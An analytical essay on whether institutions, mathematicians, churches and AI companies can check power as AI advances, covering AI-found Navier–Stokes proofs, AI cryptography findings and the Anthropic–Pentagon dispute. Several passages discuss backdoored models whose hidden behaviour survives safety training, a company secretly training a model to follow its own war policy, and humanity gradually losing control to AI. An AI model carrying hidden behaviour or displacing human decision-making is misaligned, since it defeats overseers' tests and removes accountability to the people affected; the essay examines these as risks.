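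In a draft of the article, Hartzog and Silbey imagine a tax office that demands $100,000 in back taxes because its AI system flagged them as unpaid. Officials cannot explain the figure, so the taxpayer has no reasoning to dispute and cannot tell whether a neighbour in the same position would owe as much. A judge who let AI choose a prison sentence would create the same problem. Hartzog and Silbey also expect AI to weaken learning at universities, draw research towards average ideas and questions with numerical answers, and make students trust their professors less. Newspapers must compete for attention with large amounts of cheap generated text, and a language model cannot replace a reporter who is willing to anger powerful people.

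### Compared to what?

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that Hartzog and Silbey never say what they are comparing AI with. In an abstract reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he argues that they describe courts, universities and newspapers as they ought to work, with too little attention to how they work now. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer may have to choose between a flawed chatbot and no help at all.

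Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, finds this objection somewhat beside the point. He thinks the article's strength is that it treats institutions as valuable social processes, not just as suppliers of legal advice or degrees. A chatbot could help more clients and still weaken the habits that lead people to accept a court's decision. But Horwitz also notes that trust in institutions, and their members' willingness to follow their rules, were declining long before chatbots, and he sees AI as speeding up that decline.

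The draft claims that AI "can only look backwards" because AI systems depend on knowledge that people have already produced. The mathematical results of 2026 have since refuted this, at least for subjects that need no new experiments. A footnote also weakens the argument that institutions must decay. When commercial legal databases offered law schools cheap access if the schools trained students on their products, some schools built free databases instead and helped others do the same. Munger, in *Saving Academics from Themselves*, similarly expects the university to survive AI, though he warns that people may not like the result.

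The worry about training is harder to dismiss, because it can come true without anyone intending it. A professor saves time by giving a research assistant's work to a chatbot, but if many professors do this, the result can be a shortage of experienced researchers years later.

### The argument from need

A university that avoids all this damage could still lose influence over a government that no longer needs its scholars. Medieval popes lost influence this way once kings could hire educated laymen, which did not require the Church's own schools to get worse.

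Suppose the scholars who keep the salt kingdom's accounts threaten to stop work unless the king drops a tax that brings him 9,000 coins. He would lose 1,000 coins a month without accounts, and training replacements takes two years, so a strike would cost him 24,000 coins and he would do better to drop the tax. If a machine could take over the accounts within a month, the strike would cost him only 1,000 coins and he could ignore the threat. The scholars might keep their college, their salaries and everyone's respect, but threatening to strike would no longer give the king a reason to drop the tax.

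In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning from scholars to people in general. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they could not run without people. A government that depends on people's taxes, labour and military service has to keep them reasonably content. As AI does more of the work at lower cost, companies and governments that refuse to use it will fall behind their rivals. Losing influence in one area also makes losses elsewhere harder to resist. For example, companies that need few workers could use their profits to change the laws that protect workers. Kulveit and colleagues think that humanity could permanently lose control of its future in this way, without anyone planning a takeover.

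If governments and companies already needed scholars less, we would expect lower enrolment, fewer academic jobs and less research money, especially in subjects where AI is strongest. American enrolment shows little sign of a general decline. The National Student Clearinghouse, which collects records from colleges, found that total enrolment rose by about 1 per cent in autumn 2025. Enrolment in computer science fell after years of growth, which fits this expectation, but the fall may partly reflect a drop that year in international graduate students, many of whom study computing. These figures are an early test at best, since they predate the strongest models and students choose their courses well in advance.

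Research funding became much less secure in 2025 for political reasons, as at Harvard and Columbia. The government was willing to stop research it had chosen to pay for. This is a problem for the argument from need, because being useful gave universities little protection even before AI could do much of their work.

AI may also create a new need for experts. A government that relies on an AI system's conclusions will want to know whether they are right, and may have to convince others that they are. Scholars who can check the system's work could gain influence by doing so.

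### The Navier–Stokes proofs

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer. A proof of blowup in a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force also counts as an answer under the institute's official statement of the problem.

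Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing blowups driven by rougher forces. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic researcher working with him privately, used language models from Anthropic and OpenAI to extend this approach to smooth forces. On 7 September 2026 they published proofs of blowup for three related systems, including the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. The mathematician Terence Tao called this a breakthrough in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, a post on his blog What's new, although the work did not quite reach Navier–Stokes.

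The next day, OpenAI published a proof for Navier–Stokes with a smooth external force. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and used about 130 billion tokens, according to 홍 (2026) in *AI 수학풀이, 인류 지적활동 위협"⋯필즈상 25인의 경고*.

Buckmaster said OpenAI had taken up this approach only after hearing of his progress. He had put his unpublished drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and wanted to know whether the company had trained its model on them. OpenAI denied using his work. China Newsweek reported that the company could not completely rule out that user data had played an indirect role in training. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reported that OpenAI said Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the model. These statements may both be true, but outsiders lack the training records needed to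 check them.

Buckmaster and Alpöge went further on 20 November, when they published a proof of blowup with no outside force. Together with Matei Coiculescu, they did the same for the Euler equations. Tao reported both results in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). AI did much of the work on these proofs too.

Mathematicians can trust all these Navier–Stokes results without trusting whoever announced them, because a computer can check the proofs. Each proof states the theorem and every step in a formal language, such as Lean, and a small program tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Finding the proof may take thousands of agents, but anyone with the files and a suitable computer can repeat the check. A medieval lawyer who doubted a pope's quotation from an old decree had much more trouble checking it, because the pope controlled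 the archive.

Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the problem mathematicians meant to solve. The check also doesn't show who had the main idea, how much people helped the model or what its training data contained. It doesn't explain why the theorem is true either, so mathematicians can get a reliable result without the understanding that Hila thinks a profession needs. Buckmaster and Alpöge verified their Euler proof in Lean on 22 August and then worked around the clock to understand it. They published under pressure two weeks later, and Buckmaster apologised for the write-up, calling it "AI slop".

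### What mathematicians can still withhold

On 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao used Navier–Stokes as an example of how AI could harm a field. His posts, collected in eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026), described a company that uses enormous computing power to search in secret and solves the problem while adding almost nothing to mathematics.

On 11 September Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration against the race to solve famous problems. They argue that the purpose of mathematics is "conceptual understanding and insight", and that mass-producing proofs endangers the human culture that creates them. More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week. Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, notes that Tao had appeared in a promotional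 video for OpenAI months earlier. Stanislav Smirnov, another signatory, told China Newsweek that friends had compared complaining mathematicians to labourers replaced by an excavator. He replied that a better comparison is an archaeological dig, where an excavator works faster but may destroy what the diggers are looking for.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind answered that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed. Some human proofs, such as the classification of finite simple groups, already run to thousands of pages, too many for any one person to absorb fully. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agreed that mathematics faced a crisis but thought the declaration ranked understanding above problem-solving. Many mathematicians, including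 Gowers, care most about solving problems and value understanding as a means to that end.

Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, offers a possible answer to the argument from need. He calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematics and human understanding its product. On this view, machines that produce theorems have not replaced mathematicians. He may be right about what makes mathematics valuable, but mathematicians' bargaining power depends on what their funders want. A spy agency that wants to break a cipher, for example, might be satisfied with theorems and proofs alone.

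Mathematicians had begun organising before September. The Leiden Declaration of June 2026 grew out of a workshop held in Leiden the previous year (Leiden University, 2026). IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* reports the declaration's warning that mathematics could lose control of its research agenda to commercial interests. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* lists the declaration's recommendations, which include disclosing the use of AI, crediting other people's work properly and thinking carefully about which tools to use.

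None of this penalises a company much. Mathematicians can refuse to appear in advertisements, test unreleased models or referee papers, but a company needs referees less when a computer can check its proofs. The Clay Institute will award its prize only for a solution that mathematicians generally accept, but OpenAI reportedly has no plans to claim it. Still, companies seem to want mathematicians' approval. OpenAI put Tao in a video and gave Gowers early access to its models. The approval of people like them would be worth less if they could not also criticise the company.

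### Two announcements about cryptography

In cryptography, publishing a proof can do damage. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which protects messages with hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Governments are adopting it because they expect it to resist quantum computers. The Record (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that an internal Claude model found the results and that their proofs are machine-checked in Lean.

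Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems, while the other describes a new attack, a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. Its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size n, but much more slowly than an exponential such as 2^n. For n = 1,000, one quasi-polynomial formula, n^(log₂ n), gives about 10^30 steps, while 2^n gives about 10^301.

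Lean could confirm the mathematics, but not whether the attack threatened systems that people use. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), examined that question in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*. It found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, two American standards built on lattices. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised people to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography. On 3 December NIST, the American standards agency, said it remained confident in its standards. A cryptographer who doubts either conclusion can read Anthropic's papers and try to prove it wrong.

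Two days later Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) named no algorithms and gave no methods. The companies had told the American government first, and they said the public faced no immediate threat. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed the discovery was new and valid, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

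The companies had a good reason to withhold the methods, since criminals and foreign governments could have used them before anyone replaced the vulnerable systems. There is also indirect evidence for the claim, because two competitors made it together and both moved up their own switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027. But an academic cryptographer without a briefing cannot work out which systems to replace first, or whether the companies have overstated or understated the danger. The experts who were briefed may well be right, but governments chose them, so people who distrust those governments have less reason to believe the experts.

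Cryptographers could test the claim even if the companies don't publish the attack. An outside group could create new keys for a system that the companies say they can break, give them the public halves and ask them to recover the secret ones. Success would show that the attack works. If it still takes too much computing power to use on full-sized keys, the group could start with smaller ones. The companies would have to tell the group which system to test, but they could do so in confidence. They could also publish a digital fingerprint of their papers now, so that when the papers appear, anyone could confirm that the companies had not altered them.

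### What outside experts need

Experts can assess unreleased models only if companies give them access. Gowers disclosed that he has contacts in OpenAI's mathematics group, free use of its Pro models, and early access to some models, typically a few days before release. OpenAI has never paid him. He mentioned this in the hope that readers would not dismiss his views, and his openness helps them judge what he writes. But a company can usually withdraw such access without explanation, so a reviewer who wants to see the next model has some reason to soften criticism of the current one. A contract that the company could not cancel after a bad review would leave reviewers freer to criticise its models.

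Computing power matters less for checking a proof than for repeating the search that found it. 130 billion tokens would cost $65,000 at the price of text written by Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5 model. A model strong enough for Navier–Stokes would probably cost many times more, and outsiders could not have bought access to the internal model OpenAI used.

They would also need records of how the company got its result. Buckmaster says OpenAI first told him that its model had been given only the problem statement, and that he then learned a whole team had been involved and had tried the model on easier problems first. A reviewer who could read the prompts, logs and failed attempts could judge how much the model had done by itself. The reviewer would also need the training records to settle whether Buckmaster's drafts had influenced the model. A company could reasonably ask for confidentiality,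 as long as it did not get to approve the reviewer's conclusions.

A reviewer's income matters most where no program can check the answer. Readers may reasonably consider Nguyen's job at Google DeepMind when he predicts that the medallists' objections will age badly, though it does not affect whether a Lean proof is valid. Perlman disclosed that Claude helped him draft his reply to Hartzog and Silbey, and Horwitz adds that Perlman's law school is embracing AI enthusiastically. Buckmaster paid for his AI tools, including a large bill to OpenAI, from his own research funds, so he did not risk losing a grant from the company when he criticised it. Scholars with less money may have to accept free access from the companies they want to assess.

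AI makes it somewhat easier for outsiders to check AI companies, because a small group can now do work that once needed a large one. Buckmaster and Alpöge produced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's within eleven weeks of OpenAI announcing it. They were not outsiders to the AI industry, though, since Alpöge works for Anthropic and they had relied on commercial models in their earlier work. A mathematician who uses one company's model to check another's claims depends on the first company to keep selling access, unless an open-weight model is good enough.

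## The papacy and the AI firms as checks in 2026

Scholars who need an AI company's permission to study its models are poorly placed to restrain it. The Catholic Church needs no such permission. It has its own income, and its cardinals still choose the pope, whom no company or government can dismiss. AI companies are a newer candidate for an independent check on governments, because one of them spent much of 2026 resisting a Pentagon demand.

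### Leo XIV on responsibility for AI

Leo XIV became pope in May 2025. He took his name partly from Leo XIII, who defended workers during the industrial revolution in the encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) *Rerum Novarum*. Leo XIV signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and published it ten days later. According to the commentary *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* (2026), the encyclical centers on human dignity and asks the Church to guide technology with ethics and justice. The day after signing it, Leo set up a commission on AI that brings together seven Vatican bodies.

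On 30 October he spoke to AI researchers at the Vatican in more practical terms. He warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, and said that humans must keep oversight of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. AFP's *ローマ教皇、AIに法的人格や権利を与えるべきではないと主張「機械は人間ではない」* (2026) reports that he wanted developers of AI agents to answer for what the agents do. If the law treated an AI agent as a person, an insurer could blame the agent for wrongly refusing to pay for an operation, and a general could blame one for bombing a school.

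Leo also called for international oversight and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, according to Kathpress' *Leo XIV. drängt auf internationale Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz*. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026) reports that he said the "most urgent" challenge was to find international institutions that would put ethical principles into practice. This was realistic, because Leo would need a legislature, a court or a large customer to act on his teaching, much as medieval popes restrained kings mainly when someone with an army had a use for papal judgments.

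People in AI seem to want Pope Leo's approval. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, attended the presentation of the encyclical, according to Wikipedia's *Magnifica Humanitas*. Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads an organisation concerned about AI's risks, praised the Vatican's "strong moral leadership", according to Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI*. Such people benefit from being associated with a pope, but Leo could use that to put pressure on a company only if he were willing to say publicly which companies' conduct he rejects.

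### American churches in AI politics

American Protestants had taken up the subject earlier. In 2023 the Southern Baptist Convention, the country's largest Protestant denomination, passed a resolution asking governments and companies to develop AI with great care. In May 2025 the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to President Trump, supporting AI tools that could cure diseases but opposing machines smarter than people that nobody could control. That October religious leaders joined scientists and politicians in calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it.

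In March 2026 a group of Catholic theologians and ethicists filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a coalition of largely religious investors, joined another brief the next month. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists both in its docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

It is hard to find a law, contract or company decision that changed because of any of this. The new commission changed how the Vatican organises its own work. The court that received the theologians' brief ruled against Anthropic. The company's refusal to allow autonomous warfare matches the pope's position, but its terms for the Pentagon contained that restriction before he published the encyclical. The churches' best defence is that such teaching works slowly. *Rerum Novarum* had not visibly changed any law by the end of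 1891, the year it was published, and Catholic unions and political parties took decades to act on it.

Churches have ways to press AI companies that are much harder to ignore than a resolution or an open letter. Some own shares, and many have pastors and members who use AI products. A denomination could ask its members to give up a particular chatbot, as Shirazi asked Iranians to give up tobacco in his fatwa. It could also have every congregation discuss the same bill on the same Sunday, so that members would know how many others had heard about it.

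### What Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history of the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for the Pentagon, letting it use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and even for offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these prohibitions as a security problem at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

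That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI would make possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

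Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If that was true, Anthropic's two restrictions would have blocked little that the Pentagon wanted to do. The larger disagreement was over who would decide what the restrictions covered. For example, American agencies can buy some people's location records from commercial data brokers, and a model could combine millions of these into profiles of where people worship and whom they meet. Government lawyers might consider that lawful, while Anthropic might call it mass surveillance.

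On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable.

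Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, although Anthropic had to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

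The negotiations continued anyway. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice that it was a supply chain risk, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei emailed him new contract language and said they were "very close".

### What rivals did and what courts decided

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. In a memo that soon leaked, Amodei told his staff that the agreement's safeguards were "safety theater". Hegseth had already told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. The Pentagon could turn to another supplier for what Anthropic was withholding, as Henry IV had turned to a rival pope.

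But people across the industry defended Anthropic. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting it, and so did technology trade associations. A company can want a competitor's contract and still fear being punished the same way next.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had not given it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company, but she rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

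Lin relied heavily on the fact that Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and that the Pentagon and its contractors test each model before using it. Officials had claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's "black box" model, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

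The appeals court in Washington, which heard the case under the other law, was more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend the designation, partly because the country was in an active military conflict. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). On 25 September she and Judge Gregory Katsas ruled that the Pentagon had "ample support" for excluding Claude (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

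The majority's worry has some basis. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a paper led by Anthropic researchers, showed that a model can carry a hidden behaviour that later safety training fails to remove, so the Pentagon's tests might miss one. But OpenAI's models could also carry hidden behaviours. This risk is a reason to treat Anthropic differently only if Anthropic is more likely to plant one, and the best evidence the government offered for that was the company's public arguments with it.

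Under the two rulings, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own supply chain but may not force the rest of the economy to avoid Anthropic. That could change, because on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

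### How independent is an AI company?

A government can threaten a company's income without being its main customer. Anthropic could afford to lose its Pentagon agreement, which was worth at most $200 million over two years, but Hegseth's wider ban was a greater threat. Anthropic told Lin's court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, because many of its customers also work for the military. Amazon and Google, which provide much of its computing power, have Pentagon contracts too. If they had obeyed Hegseth's announcement literally, Anthropic might have had trouble running Claude at all.

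No official appoints Anthropic's executives, which puts them in a stronger position than Egypt's grand mufti or a Ming censor. But officials can withdraw the security clearances and certifications the company needs to sell to the government. Its independence in 2026 depended largely on the courts, as Harvard's did.

Anthropic's following is harder to judge, because using a company's product shows little loyalty to it. After the ban, more than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had fears and doubts about being associated with it. Its most useful supporters had reputations of their own, so judges could not easily dismiss them all as partisans of one AI company. They included retired military officers, 149 former judges, the American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute.

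Anthropic can withhold little except its next model, because the Pentagon can keep using the one it has. The threat to withhold the next model is serious when that model is much better than its rivals. In April 2026, while the government was still defending the designation in court, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss collaborating on Mythos, a new model especially useful for cybersecurity. The National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly already starting to use it. Anthropic's advantage lasts only until another company catches up, which may take months in this industry.

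### Can the staff refuse?

A company's employees can refuse, as well as its executives. In July 1945, 70 scientists working on the atomic bomb signed a petition asking President Truman not to use it on Japan without first making peace terms public. Truman probably never saw the petition. By then the scientists had almost finished their work, and the army no longer needed their cooperation to drop the bomb.

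Google's employees protested earlier and with more success. In 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. But other companies took over the work. In 2024 Google fired about 50 people after employees held sit-ins against a cloud contract with Israel, and in 2025 it dropped its promise on weapons.

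OpenAI's staff showed the most power in November 2023, after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman returned within days. Like the masters of Paris in 1229, they could move together to another patron who wanted them. They used this power to defend the head of the company against the board that was supposed to supervise him, so a staff able to stop a dangerous project could also stop someone from investigating it.

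Automated research will probably weaken such threats. Suppose a surveillance system takes 1,000 months of skilled work, which 100 engineers can finish in ten months. If 60 refuse, the other 40 need 25 months, a delay of 15 months. If AI does nine-tenths of the work, the full team needs one month and the remaining 40 need two and a half, so the same refusal delays the company by only six weeks.

The refusal could still matter if the 60 included the only people who could check the AI's work. Employees can also tell outsiders what the company is doing, which depends more on what they know than on the work they do. But a company with 40 engineers has fewer people who might speak up than a company with 4,000, and can watch each of them more closely. The models may also refuse some work. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the model should not help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power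 illegitimately, although the company wrote that rule and could change it.

### A check or a rival ruler?

The government's supporters say Anthropic was trying to govern. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a group close to the administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, but not a company's chief executive. A Pentagon official also told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said, at a meeting in December 2025, that the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to either restriction, which an officer facing an incoming missile would hardly have time to do.

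Anthropic answers that it refused only to sell its own product for two purposes and never tried to stop the Pentagon from buying another. Lin found no evidence that it had sought any role in military decisions beyond those limits. A company that refuses a job and walks away does not control the military by doing so, just as a doctor who refuses to take part in executions does not control the prison. Hegseth could have ended the dispute by changing suppliers. The measures he took instead make more sense as a warning to other companies than as protection against sabotage.

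This answer works best when the government has a choice of suppliers. If only one company's model could stop a major cyberattack, the company's refusal to supply it would in effect decide how the country defended itself. As a company becomes harder to replace, it therefore becomes a stronger check but also comes closer to being a ruler. How it uses its position also matters. Gregory VII first told Germans that they need not obey Henry and later gave the kingdom to Rudolf. An AI company would take a similar step if it went from openly refusing to sell a model to secretly training one to follow the company's own policy in a war. The government said it feared this, but the court record contains no sign that Anthropic planned or did it.

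In November 2026 the argument spread to whether people should keep making the decisions. Axios reported on 25 November, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, both said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. They also had a commercial reason to set themselves apart from it. Newsweek reported, in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report.

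Amodei distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car. The distinction is useful, but many government decisions are tasks. Setting one family's benefits or approving one visa may look routine, yet an AI that did this for everyone would be doing much of the work of governing. Its developer would then have far more influence than a supplier that turns down a contract. This is the strongest reason to take Leo's point about responsibility seriously, since a citizen would need to know whether to blame the agency, the developer or both.

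### Outside auditors by 31 December

The AI companies also need to be checked. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the voluntary accord the White House announced in September.

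The companies must therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. They will presumably pay the auditors, and would prefer ones who are easy to work with. Financial auditing shows the danger. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services, so a frank audit could have cost it both. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. Congress then barred auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit, and made those companies' independent directors responsible for hiring the auditors.

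AI auditors would need similar protection, along with access to training records and the right to publish their main findings. A company that dismissed its auditor should have to explain why in public. The auditors could then find out whether a company had changed a model's political answers because an official asked it to, which outside researchers can investigate only indirectly. The White House is unlikely to include such audits in the standards, since the request might come from its own staff, but Congress or a court could require them.
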